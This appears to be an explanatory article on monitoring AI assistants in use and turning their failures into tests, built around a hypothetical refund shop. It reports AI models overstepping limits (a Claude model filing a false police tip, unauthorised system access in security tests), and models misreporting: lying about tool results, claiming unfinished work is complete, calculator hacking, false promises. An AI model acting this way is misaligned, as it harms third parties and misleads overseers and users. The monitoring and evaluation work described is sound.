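The shop should choose a threshold by comparing each row with the next. Moving from strict to medium catches 60 more failures for 93 more hours of review, or about an hour and a half per failure. Moving from medium to loose catches 16 more for another 400 hours, or 25 hours per failure. If an hour of review costs $20 and an uncaught false promise costs the shop $60, the extra review is worth it only up to the medium threshold. In general, the shop should keep lowering the threshold as long as the next alarm's chance of being right, multiplied by the cost of a missed failure, exceeds the cost of reviewing that alarm. Here a review costs $1, so an alarm is worth reading if it has more than a one-in-60 chance of being right.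 If a missed failure could injure someone, alarms with a much lower chance of being right would be worth reading.

A second check can reduce the work. If a stronger judge model reads the 2,176 flagged conversations and forwards 90% of the real failures and 5% of the false alarms, employees receive 162 failures and 100 false alarms, which take 13 hours to read. The 5% figure may be too optimistic, since the judge may make the same mistakes as the first monitor.

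The shop also needs to know what the monitor misses, which is harder to find out. The 20 missed failures lie among nearly 98,000 unflagged conversations, so employees would have to read roughly 15,000 of those conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend testing the monitors, for example with synthetic inputs. The shop could plant 100 false promises in a copy of last week's conversations and count how many the monitor flags. This test takes little work, but it measures detection only for the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

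### Finding problems that nobody has described

Most monitors need a description of what to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses signs of user dissatisfaction to look for unexpected problems. Judge models read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it and pick out conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. They then assess whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change, and quote the evidence. Models then group the results by theme. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. In another, it misread an ambiguous request and wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows of the user's data.

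Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. A worsening mood would be a weak alarm. If the same doubling held for the shop's failures, a reviewer would have to read about 250 of these conversations to find one failure, instead of 500. And if the mood worsened in 10% of conversations, those would contain only about 18% of the failures. The method is more useful for discovering new kinds of failure, because a few examples can be enough to reveal one.

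It also depends on users reacting to the problem. The judges flagged one conversation in which ChatGPT had helped with a possible romance scam, but only because the user's pleas for money sounded distressed. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". At the refund shop, the signal could be misleading, since a customer who receives a false promise leaves happy, while one who is correctly refused may not. The shop would do better to link each conversation to the customer's next one, in which a customer who was given a false promise asks where the money is.

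Sheahan compared the judges' findings for several ChatGPT models with what people already knew about them. The judges detected, for example, that GPT-5 had a less colloquial tone than GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the method finds real differences, but it can't show how many unknown problems remain. On a separate test set with expert labels, GPT-5 was a better judge than the older models o3 and o1. That set contained more problems than ordinary traffic does, so OpenAI can't use the results to estimate how many false alarms to expect in use.

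### How long a failure goes unnoticed

The damage from a fault depends on how often it causes failures and how long it stays in place:

failures before repair = weekly failures × (weeks to detection + weeks to repair).

A fault in handling sale items that causes 40 failures a week will have caused about six if the shop notices it after one day, and 320 if it notices after eight weeks. A monitor that misses half of these failures could still reveal the fault on the first day, so for frequent faults, checking alarms promptly can matter more than detecting every failure.

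When an action is rare but has serious consequences, even the first failure may matter. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages on 18 July. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in a police form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out forms.

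The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If an officer had taken the tip seriously, a correction two months later might have come too late to prevent wasted work or distress to the victim's family. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

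Another incident went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but the scan had left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and Anthropic only found these in August. A more accurate judge model wouldn't have caught this incident, because it would never have received the relevant transcript.

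Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A reviewer that wrongly flagged just one in 10,000 of those 9.2 million transcripts would have left people with about 920 false alarms.

Scans like these find an action after it has happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that works in real time. If a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. False alarms do more harm when a monitor blocks actions. At the shop, the monitor with a 2% false-alarm rate would interrupt 1,996 good conversations a week. The shop can usually review a promise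 the next day and correct it by email before the customer posts the coat. But if the assistant can also send money, the shop has more reason to check a payment before it leaves the account.

### How much evidence comes from live systems?

Companies sell many monitoring tools, but few publish evidence that the tools work. In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 of the 94 sources present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled one, and only nine report one in live production. Most of the 45 are vendors' websites. One company, for example, advertises without a formal evaluation that its product helps engineers resolve incidents 20% to 30% faster. Sources that cover generative AI are especially likely to be tool websites, which make up 33 of the 50.

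The review excluded methods without evidence of practical use, so these numbers cover tools that practitioners have built or adopted. Researchers have tested many other monitors, including SelfOracle, on datasets or in simulators. Those experiments can compare detection methods under controlled conditions, but they can't show how a monitor performs when true outcomes arrive late and overworked employees read its alarms. Even the evaluations that Naveed and colleagues found mostly measure accuracy, speed and data quality. They rarely measure whether monitoring improved results for the business or its staff.

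The most common difficulty in the review, which 31 sources mention, is finding the cause of a problem after an alarm. An employee who confirms that the system made a false promise about a gift still doesn't know whether the prompt, the order data or the model caused it. One way to find out is to turn the conversation into a test and change one detail at a time.

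## How do failures seen in use become new tests?

Suppose the refund shop's monitor flags this message, and an employee confirms that the assistant wrongly promised a refund:

"hi its Priya Nair, my sister got me a coat in ur sale for my birthday (order 4471902) and its too small, can i get the money back? also when does the leeds shop open"

The employee can email Priya a correction the same day. But about 40 customers a week receive the same false promise, so the shop needs a test that fails while the fault exists, passes once it is fixed and fails again if it returns.

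### Capturing and reproducing the failure

A test needs more than the text of the conversation, because the answer also depended on the prompt, the model version, the order record and the date. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026), two engineers at Microsoft, describe a tool they built that records most of this automatically. It saves the input and output each time an AI agent calls its model, calls a tool or chooses between routes, along with details such as the model version. It captures what a component reads from elsewhere, such as the system clock, only if developers mark that as a recording point too. A refund assistant's developers would have to mark the clock, since return periods depend on the date.

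Chronicle removes secrets and personal data before it stores anything. The shop would replace Priya's name and order number with invented ones in the same format. Dates need more care because blanking them would hide how long ago her sister bought the coat. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash adjusts old timestamps in its tests but keeps the intervals between them.

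In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. At first, Anthropic couldn't reproduce the problems in its own use or with its tests. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different versions from customers, and one bug appeared only in stale sessions. Recording the version and the state of the session would remove both obstacles.

The shop can replay a recorded conversation, but if it replays every output, including the model's, it will get the same false promise no matter what it has fixed. Chronicle lets developers choose which parts run live. In one of its six example incidents, an agent uses an order number as the refund amount, and the fix is a cap in the refund tool. The test replays the model's recorded request and runs the tool live to check whether the cap blocks the refund.

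Chawla and Koul's tests gave the right verdict on all six incidents, but the two had written the incidents, repairs and tests together. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests detected 51, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. No test built from these recordings could have detected 110 of the others, because each recording covers only one input. For example, a refund far above the cap won't reveal a change that lowers the cap slightly.

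Priya's failure is in the model's answer, so reproducing it requires running the model live, and its answers will vary. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that current testing frameworks offer little help with reproducing such failures. The employee runs the conversation 20 times and gets a false promise in 16 runs, so a single rerun would have had a one-in-five chance of missing the failure.

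Longer conversations are harder to replay because, if the chatbot's first answer changes, the customer's recorded reply may no longer make sense. At DoorDash, a language model turns each transcript into a scenario that describes the customer's story, manner and aim. A second model plays the customer, and stand-in services supply the order data and refund decisions. Gong and Bamba (2026), in *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots*, explain that each scenario comes from one transcript, so developers can trace a failing test back to a real case. In their example, a simulated customer reports that three cookies and some pulled pork are missing and receives a $55 refund. The chatbot passes the checks for identifying the issue and not inventing facts, but fails the check for following company policy.

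### Reducing and grouping

The employee now changes one detail at a time to find out what the failure depends on.

| Version of the message | False promises in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Full message | 16 |
| Without the question about Leeds | 15 |
| Without the birthday and the size | 17 |
| Priya bought the coat herself in the sale | 1 |
| Her sister bought it at full price | None possible: a refund is right |

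Twenty runs are enough to distinguish 16 failures from 1, but not from 15 or 17, so the details about Leeds, the birthday and the size can go, but the gift has to stay. The version without the sale can't test for this fault because removing the sale changes the correct answer. This leaves "My sister bought me a coat in your sale. Can I return it?" and the order record. The shop should keep the original wording as a second test, since a tidy message is easier for the model to recognise as a test.

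The same method helps find the cause. If adding the words "sale item" to the order record reduces the false promises to one in 20, the assistant probably wasn't getting that information clearly enough.

Without grouping, this one fault would add about 2,000 nearly identical tests a year. The shop can group failures by topic, as DoorDash does with its transcripts, or by similar wording. These groups are provisional. If a repair fixes nine of the ten cases in a group, the tenth probably has another cause.

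Grouping failures also helps a team decide what to fix first. DoorDash used to receive about one piece of employee feedback a day on its ordering assistant. Automated judges now score 2,000 sessions a day, and the company uses the results to find recurring failures.

### Settling the correct answer

A tool that writes tests from recordings might save whatever the system did as the expected answer. In this case, it would create a test that passes only if the system makes the false promise. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports how often this happens in ordinary software. The researchers inserted faults into past code changes, had language models write regression tests for them, and accepted the tests without checking them. For 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults, the tests treated the faulty behavior as correct and would fail if someone fixed the code. Of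 these faults, 83% to 91% remained at the end of the project history studied.

A person therefore has to decide the correct answer before the test is added to the suite. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends using only tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and storing a reference solution that passes every check to prove that the test can be passed. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the scoring rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic corrected such errors and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%.

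The test should check only what matters. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (2026) describes a tool that discards values that change from run to run before a language model writes the checks. The paper also warns that more checks don't necessarily make a better regression test. Priya's case needs only one check, which is whether the assistant promised a refund. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) suggest checking for a specific action in simple tasks, such as whether the agent used a search tool. For complex tasks, they suggest judging the result, because there may be several good ways to reach it.

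### Variants for making and checking the repair

A bad repair can easily pass a single test. If the shop adds "Coats from the sale can't be returned, even if a sister bought them" to the prompt, Priya's test will pass. The shop therefore generates 40 variants. In half of them, the customer received a sale item as a gift and the assistant should refuse. In the rest, a small difference means the assistant should give a refund, for example because the gift was bought at full price or the coat is faulty. Anthropic gives a similar reason for testing both when a behavior should occur and when it shouldn't. If developers only test whether an agent searches the web when it should, they may end up with one that searches for almost everything.

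The shop gives half of the variants to the developer who writes the repair and hides the other half. The hidden half should contain whole kinds of case that the developer has not seen. If the developer sees variants about sisters and aunts and the hidden ones are about uncles, a rule about family gifts will pass both sets but still fail on a leaving present from a colleague. Once the developer has studied the hidden failures, the shop needs new variants for the next check.

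The repair may also damage answers unrelated to gifts, as Khani and Ribeiro found with AdaTest's repairs. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) therefore uses two separate test sets in its system for improving small language models from their failures in use. One contains confirmed failures from at least three categories. The other contains cases of different types that the model already handled correctly, and is 30% to 100% as large as the first.

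### Regression tests for outputs that vary

Suppose that after the repair, the assistant answers Priya's question correctly 95% of the time. If the shop runs the test 20 times after every later change and requires every run to pass, the test will fail with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if the assistant hasn't become worse. Running each test only once doesn't help, because a suite of 100 such tests would pass in full less than 1% of the time. Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking a change because of a single failed run and recommend tracking pass rates over larger batches.

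The rule then has to compare rates. A change has caused a regression if

p_new < p_old − δ,

where p_old and p_new are the pass rates before and after the change and δ is the largest drop that the shop will tolerate. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes three verdicts for tests of this kind. With a required pass rate, the test passes if the whole confidence interval lies at or above that rate, fails if the interval lies below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. For example, an agent that must pass 85% of runs and passes 90% of them gets an inconclusive verdict after 50 or 100 runs, and a pass after 200.

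To compare two versions with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real drop, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly

n = 8.6 · [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / (p_old − p_new)².

| Change in pass rate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 75% | 50 |
| 95% to 85% | 150 |
| 95% to 90% | 470 |
| 95% to 94% | 8,900 |

InfoQ reports that Anthropic's tests for Claude Code were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. If that meant a fall from 90% to 87%, detecting it this way would take about 1,900 runs of each version. Bhardwaj's rule also requires the observed drop to be at least δ. If the true drop is exactly δ, the observed drop will be that large only about half the time, however many runs there are, so the shop should set δ lower than the smallest drop it wants to catch.

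Sequential testing reduces the number of runs by stopping as soon as the result is clear. Suppose a test should pass 90% of the time and the shop wants to know if the rate has fallen to 80%. It starts with a score of zero, subtracts 0.12 for every pass and adds 0.69 for every failure. The test passes when the score drops to −2.25 and fails when it rises to 2.89. Twenty passes in a row are enough to stop, and so are five failures in a row. On average, this takes about 54 runs whether the rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a test with a fixed number of runs. (Bhardwaj gives 34 for the second case, which doesn't match the formula in the paper.)

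For a large suite, comparing the two versions test by test is more efficient. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 tests once on each version, and the old version passes 950 and the new one 935. If the shop treats these as two unrelated samples, a drop this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. But suppose 30 tests changed from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass. If the versions were equally good, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this bad would occur only about 2% of the time.

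In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tried this method on compressed language models. Using about 20,000 questions, it detected an accuracy drop of only 0.3 percentage points in a model with 70 billion parameters. When they reran a smaller model without changing it, 1.3% of its results flipped between right and wrong. Different hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. A few newly failing tests therefore don't prove that a change made a model worse.

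If the shop instead compares pass rates separately for each of 100 tests, about five will seem to get worse by chance at the usual 5% significance level. Bhardwaj corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test when there are many.

### Growing and pruning the suite

Anthropic recommends that the team responsible for a production incident write a test for it and keep that test in the regression suite. The idea that a system and its tests should grow together predates today's language models. *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues, 2018) calls it scenario coevolution. The paper covers systems that continue to learn, possibly after delivery to the customer. In the paper, a scenario records a situation, what the system did, whether it met its goal and how well it scored.

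Gabor and colleagues gave two main reasons for changing the tests as a learning system develops. The system may not acquire its abilities in the order that experienced testers expect, so a suite planned in advance can test the wrong things. And a system that developers keep improving against a fixed suite may become biased towards that suite. Once developers have trained the system on its hardest cases, the test generator has to find harder ones.

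In Gabor and colleagues' formal version, every scenario in the old test suite must have a counterpart in the new one that is at least as demanding. Scenarios that are still valid therefore stay, and each addition narrows what the system may do. They also wanted the final test to share as little data as possible with the evolving suite. They did not test any of this experimentally and wrote that its practical feasibility remained to be proven.

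Keeping every test takes a lot of computation when each one needs many runs. A suite of 1,000 tests with 50 runs each takes 50,000 conversations for every change to the prompt, which is half of the shop's weekly traffic. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions whose results are unlikely to flip, because they add runs without helping to detect a decline. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions with some added randomness, and 5,604 of the questions never flipped. Removing these cut the test set by almost half but kept 86% to 89% of the flips in two compressed versions of the model.

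This works well for many small changes to one model. But a new model may fail questions that the old one always answered correctly, so the shop shouldn't delete all of those questions. Anthropic moves tests that an agent has learned to pass reliably into the regression suite to catch later declines. The refund shop could run the tests whose results change most often after every edit to the prompt, and the stable ones only before switching models. It can delete duplicates. When the return period changes from 30 days to 14, it has to correct the affected tests, because a test with an outdated answer would count a wrong answer as correct.

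### Using tests to improve monitoring

The shop can also use the failures found in testing to check its monitor. Suppose the monitor flags 57 of 60 false promises about late returns but only 12 of 40 about gifts from the sale. It detects 69% overall but misses 70% of those about gifts, so the shop could lower the alarm threshold for messages that mention gifts. The shop still has to measure false alarms on ordinary conversations.

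DoorDash uses the same judges to score simulated conversations before a release and real ones afterwards. Before using a judge, staff label a sample of conversations by hand, compare the judge's verdicts with their own, and revise its instructions until it makes few enough mistakes. Warne and colleagues argue that this is feasible because checking one narrow behaviour is easier than handling a whole support case.

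Gaps in the tests show where to monitor more closely. Bhardwaj measures, for instance, what share of an agent's tools the tests have used. For sequences of actions, the total number isn't known, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen yet:

estimated total = d + f₁² / (2f₂).

Here d is the number of different sequences seen so far, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If the shop's tests have produced 30 sequences, 12 of them once and 6 twice, the estimate is 30 + 144/12 = 42, so about 12 sequences remain untested.

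Suppose the shop has few tests about gift cards, which account for 2,000 conversations a week. If employees read 1,000 conversations at random, only about 20 will concern gift cards. With a 2% failure rate on that topic, they will probably see no gift card failures. If they instead read 200 conversations about gift cards and 800 others, they should see about four. To estimate the overall failure rate from this second sample, the shop has to count each gift card conversation as 10 conversations and each of the others as about 122, because the sample contains a larger share of gift card conversations than the shop's actual traffic.

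### E-Test: choosing which events to test

Most conversations don't need a new test, and someone has to select the ones that do. *E-Test* (Qiu and Mariani, 2025) describes a tool that makes this selection for ordinary Java programs. It takes a method's code, its existing tests and an input from real use, and puts the input in one of three categories. The input is "already-tested" if it resembles an existing test, "need-test" if it is new and the program handles it correctly, and "error-prone" if it is new and the program fails.

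E-Test prompts a language model with five yes-or-no questions and chooses the class whose expected answers best match the model's. It does this without running the program.

| Question | Already-tested | Need-test | Error-prone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the input similar to the existing tests? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it cover more lines or branches of code? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Will the method work differently on it? | No | No | Yes |
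| Will the result still be correct? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Will it reveal a bug? | No | No | Yes |

If two classes match equally well, E-Test prefers error-prone to need-test and need-test to already-tested, so that it misses fewer failures.

The paper's example is a real bug in Spring Boot, a popular Java framework. One method split a network address at its colons to separate the host from the port. Its tests used only addresses in the older IPv4 format, such as 127.0.0.1:1111, which contain one colon. In use, the method received [::1]:6379, which is in the newer IPv6 format, and failed because of the extra colons. The model's answers were no, yes, yes, no and yes, which exactly match the error-prone class. After the repair, the same input becomes a need-test scenario.

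Qiu and Mariani's team evaluated E-Test, which uses a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 1,975 scenarios: 719 error-prone, 719 need-test and 537 already-tested. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, averaged over the three classes. F1 combines precision (the share of scenarios placed in a class that belong there) and recall (the share of scenarios in a class that the tool finds). E-Test scored 0.55, compared with at most 0.34 for earlier methods, at most 0.39 for language models without fine-tuning, and 0.33 for random guessing.

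E-Test's scores varied widely between the classes, from 0.78 on already-tested scenarios to 0.53 on error-prone ones and 0.34 on need-test ones. The last two classes are hard to tell apart because the team made each need-test scenario from an error-prone one by replacing the faulty code with the repaired code. E-Test also wrongly treated 6% of the already-tested scenarios as new. At that rate, the refund shop would have to review about 6,000 unnecessary candidates a week.

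In a second experiment, E-Test wrote tests for 673 documented bugs, and these tests revealed 83.2% of the failures. This figure doesn't show how many failures E-Test would find in use, because E-Test received inputs already known to trigger the bugs. If a generated test passed, E-Test prompted the language model to correct the expected result, up to five times, until the test failed. This procedure makes sense for a known bug, but it would push the model towards a wrong expected result for an input that the program handles correctly.

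Several parts of E-Test would have to change for a learned system. The question about lines and branches would help little with the refund assistant because nearly the same code runs for every message. The shop could instead ask whether the suite contains a similar combination of topic, purchase and policy rule. For the other questions, a language model predicts what a short piece of code will do, but nobody can predict the assistant's answers by reading its parameters. The shop would have to run the assistant on each candidate, probably several times, and compare the answers with its policy. It would also have to test its assumptions about which messages are equivalent, because the assistant might treat a coat from an aunt differently from one bought by a colleague.

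## Can tests built from past use predict failures after release?

The refund shop can use a regression suite built from past failures to check whether those failures have returned. To forecast how often a new model will fail, the shop needs a random sample of all its conversations.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI forecasts failures after release. In Deployment Simulation, the method the company published in June 2026, the new model writes the next reply in conversations that people held with an older model.

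### The five steps

Suppose the shop wants to replace the model behind its assistant. It would go through these steps:

1. Sample: the shop picks customer messages at random from last month's conversations. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest, including the old model's reply.
2. Regenerate: the new model writes the next reply, with the prompt and tools it would have in use.
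3. Audit: language models search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has described yet, such as inventing a discount code.
4. Freeze and forecast: the shop adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the judge model's instructions for each kind and counts the failures. If the judge flags 30 of 20,000 replies as false promises, the forecast is 0.15%.
5. Check: after the release, the same judge scores real replies with the same instructions, and the shop compares the rates.

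Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate of a given failure when model X answers messages taken from past use of model Y. They forecast that r(X), the rate of that failure after X is released, will equal r(X → Y).

The simulation stops after one new reply, so it never has to pair a customer's recorded response with an answer the customer didn't see. But it also can't show whether a customer's repeated pressure would gradually cause the new model to fail. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

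The final check can prove a forecast wrong, which is rare in testing. But it uses the same judge as the forecast, so the forecast and measured rates can match closely even if most of the judge's flags are false.

### What OpenAI forecast, and when

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, programs that call the models directly, and conversations with attached files.

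They tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as lying about the results of a tool or promising to work in the background. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in use, they registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation forecasts GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming that every rate stays where it was for GPT-5.2.
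- It also forecasts them better than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. For this comparison, the researchers converted scores on the set into rates, using the three earlier models as a guide. The set covers nine of the content categories.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in at least about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. These were still blind to the outcomes, which the researchers first looked at on 21 April. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

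After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the forecasts they were comparing with the simulation. They had miscalculated the rates for the difficult prompts and copied GPT-5.2's rate for one behaviour as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 268. Both mistakes favoured the simulation. The table gives the p-value for each comparison, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if it were no better than the other forecast.

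| Version of the forecasts | Against "nothing changes" | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes not yet seen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation therefore has no demonstrated advantage over assuming that nothing changes. Its advantage over the difficult prompts is more plausible, but Williams and colleagues warn that the corrected result shouldn't count as confirmatory. The forecasts made before the release didn't significantly beat either alternative, even though the mistakes favoured the simulation.

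### Predicting the direction of change

The simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three model changes, the rate of a content category rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, compared with seven for the difficult prompts.

Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and the difficult prompts got two right. The two methods also disagreed less than the totals suggest. They gave different answers in five cases, but three of these concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the difficult prompts, so the set predicted no change. All three reflect the same real weakness, which is that the test set is small and models have learned to pass it.

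For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in eight cases and the difficult prompts predicted it correctly in nine, which is about as good as chance. Nobody knows before a release which changes will be large, so developers can't rely on a small predicted rise.

The simulation can correctly predict whether a failure will become more or less common even when its estimated rates are wrong. It compares one simulated rate with another, so if it misses roughly the same share of failures for both models, the error largely cancels out. For hateful content, it predicted a rise from 14 to 25 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 18 to 39.

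### Predicting the rate

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table shows some of the blind forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256 | 281 | 259 |
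| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. A forecast based on the old rate could not have predicted this increase. But the simulation also predicted that made-up facts would become half as common, and they became more common. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted.

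OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Both results are less impressive than they seem. Some behaviours are about a hundred times as common as others in any model, so even a crude forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing changes, and both methods have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

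To compare the forecasts formally, Williams and colleagues used the score

−[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of flagged replies among N. A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. In practice, common behaviours have the most influence on the average. The simulation's gain on lying about tools and its loss on made-up facts were nearly equal, and calculator hacking added another large loss. Even without calculator hacking, the simulation would have scored slightly worse than the assumption that nothing changes.

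The simulation had a smaller error than the "nothing changes" forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. OpenAI's public summary reports the comparison only for the large changes. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but selecting them after the results are known puts the "nothing changes" forecast at a disadvantage, because by definition it was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in those categories.

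### New kinds of failure

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new misalignment the researchers know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. When they later ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it found the behaviour, so it would have warned OpenAI. This is encouraging, but the result concerns one fairly common behaviour, and the test was retrospective.

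An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new behaviour, as the third hypothesis predicted. The upper limit of 0.003% on the rate of any new behaviour assumes that the audit notices every new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour at that rate would occur about 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only about one in 200 such samples. If the audit can overlook a behaviour that occurs 20 times, the result is much weaker.

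### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people start asking different things or because the replay differs from real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on messages from its own period of use. The total error is then a product:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] · [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first bracket measures the effect of the changed conversations by comparing old messages with new ones in the same replay environment. The second measures the effect of an imperfect replay environment by comparing the replay with real use on the same kind of messages.

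Suppose the shop forecasts a rate of 0.10% for false promises, but the true rate is 0.24%. It then replays the new model on that model's own conversations and gets 0.12%. The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.4, with the changed conversations accounting for a factor of 1.2 and the replay environment for a factor of 2. The shop should therefore improve the replay before its sample. The two errors can also offset each other, so an accurate forecast may just be lucky.

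At OpenAI, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT users. They have since corrected this difference.

Differences between past conversations and those after release may matter more for other models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products released a few months apart, and people probably used them in similar ways. Even so, the rates often varied more from week to week while one model was in use than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods. The researchers think that sampling only the most recent conversations would have worked better than sampling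 from a long period.

OpenAI's later releases show how hard it is to check forecasts against outcomes. In April 2026, OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but called the method "still experimental". By July, it had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the outcomes, as it acknowledged when it released GPT-5.6. The replay environment was still off by a median factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the company therefore compared simulations of the two models, and predicted that Sol would make about 30% fewer false claims of completed work than GPT-5.5.

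### Replaying agents that use tools

Replay is especially difficult when a model uses tools that depend on the outside world. If the shop replays Priya's conversation two months later, the order system may show that she has already returned the coat. If the new model can reach the real payment system, it could also make a real payment by mistake during the replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read and change files, databases and online services.

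Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model play the part of the tools. To make its responses realistic, they gave it four things:

- the original conversation, so that it could return the same result for the same call and reproduce failures such as a service outage;
- a copy of the program code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of earlier tool calls and the responses to them;
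- access to online services that let it read but not change anything.

They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the real and the simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulation ran without the four aids, and 49.5% of the time when it ran with all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

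The researchers had adjusted the instructions of both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so another judge might still detect a difference. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulation won about 42% of the time. This is far higher than the win rates for invented scenarios in Petri audits, probably because most of each transcript is real.

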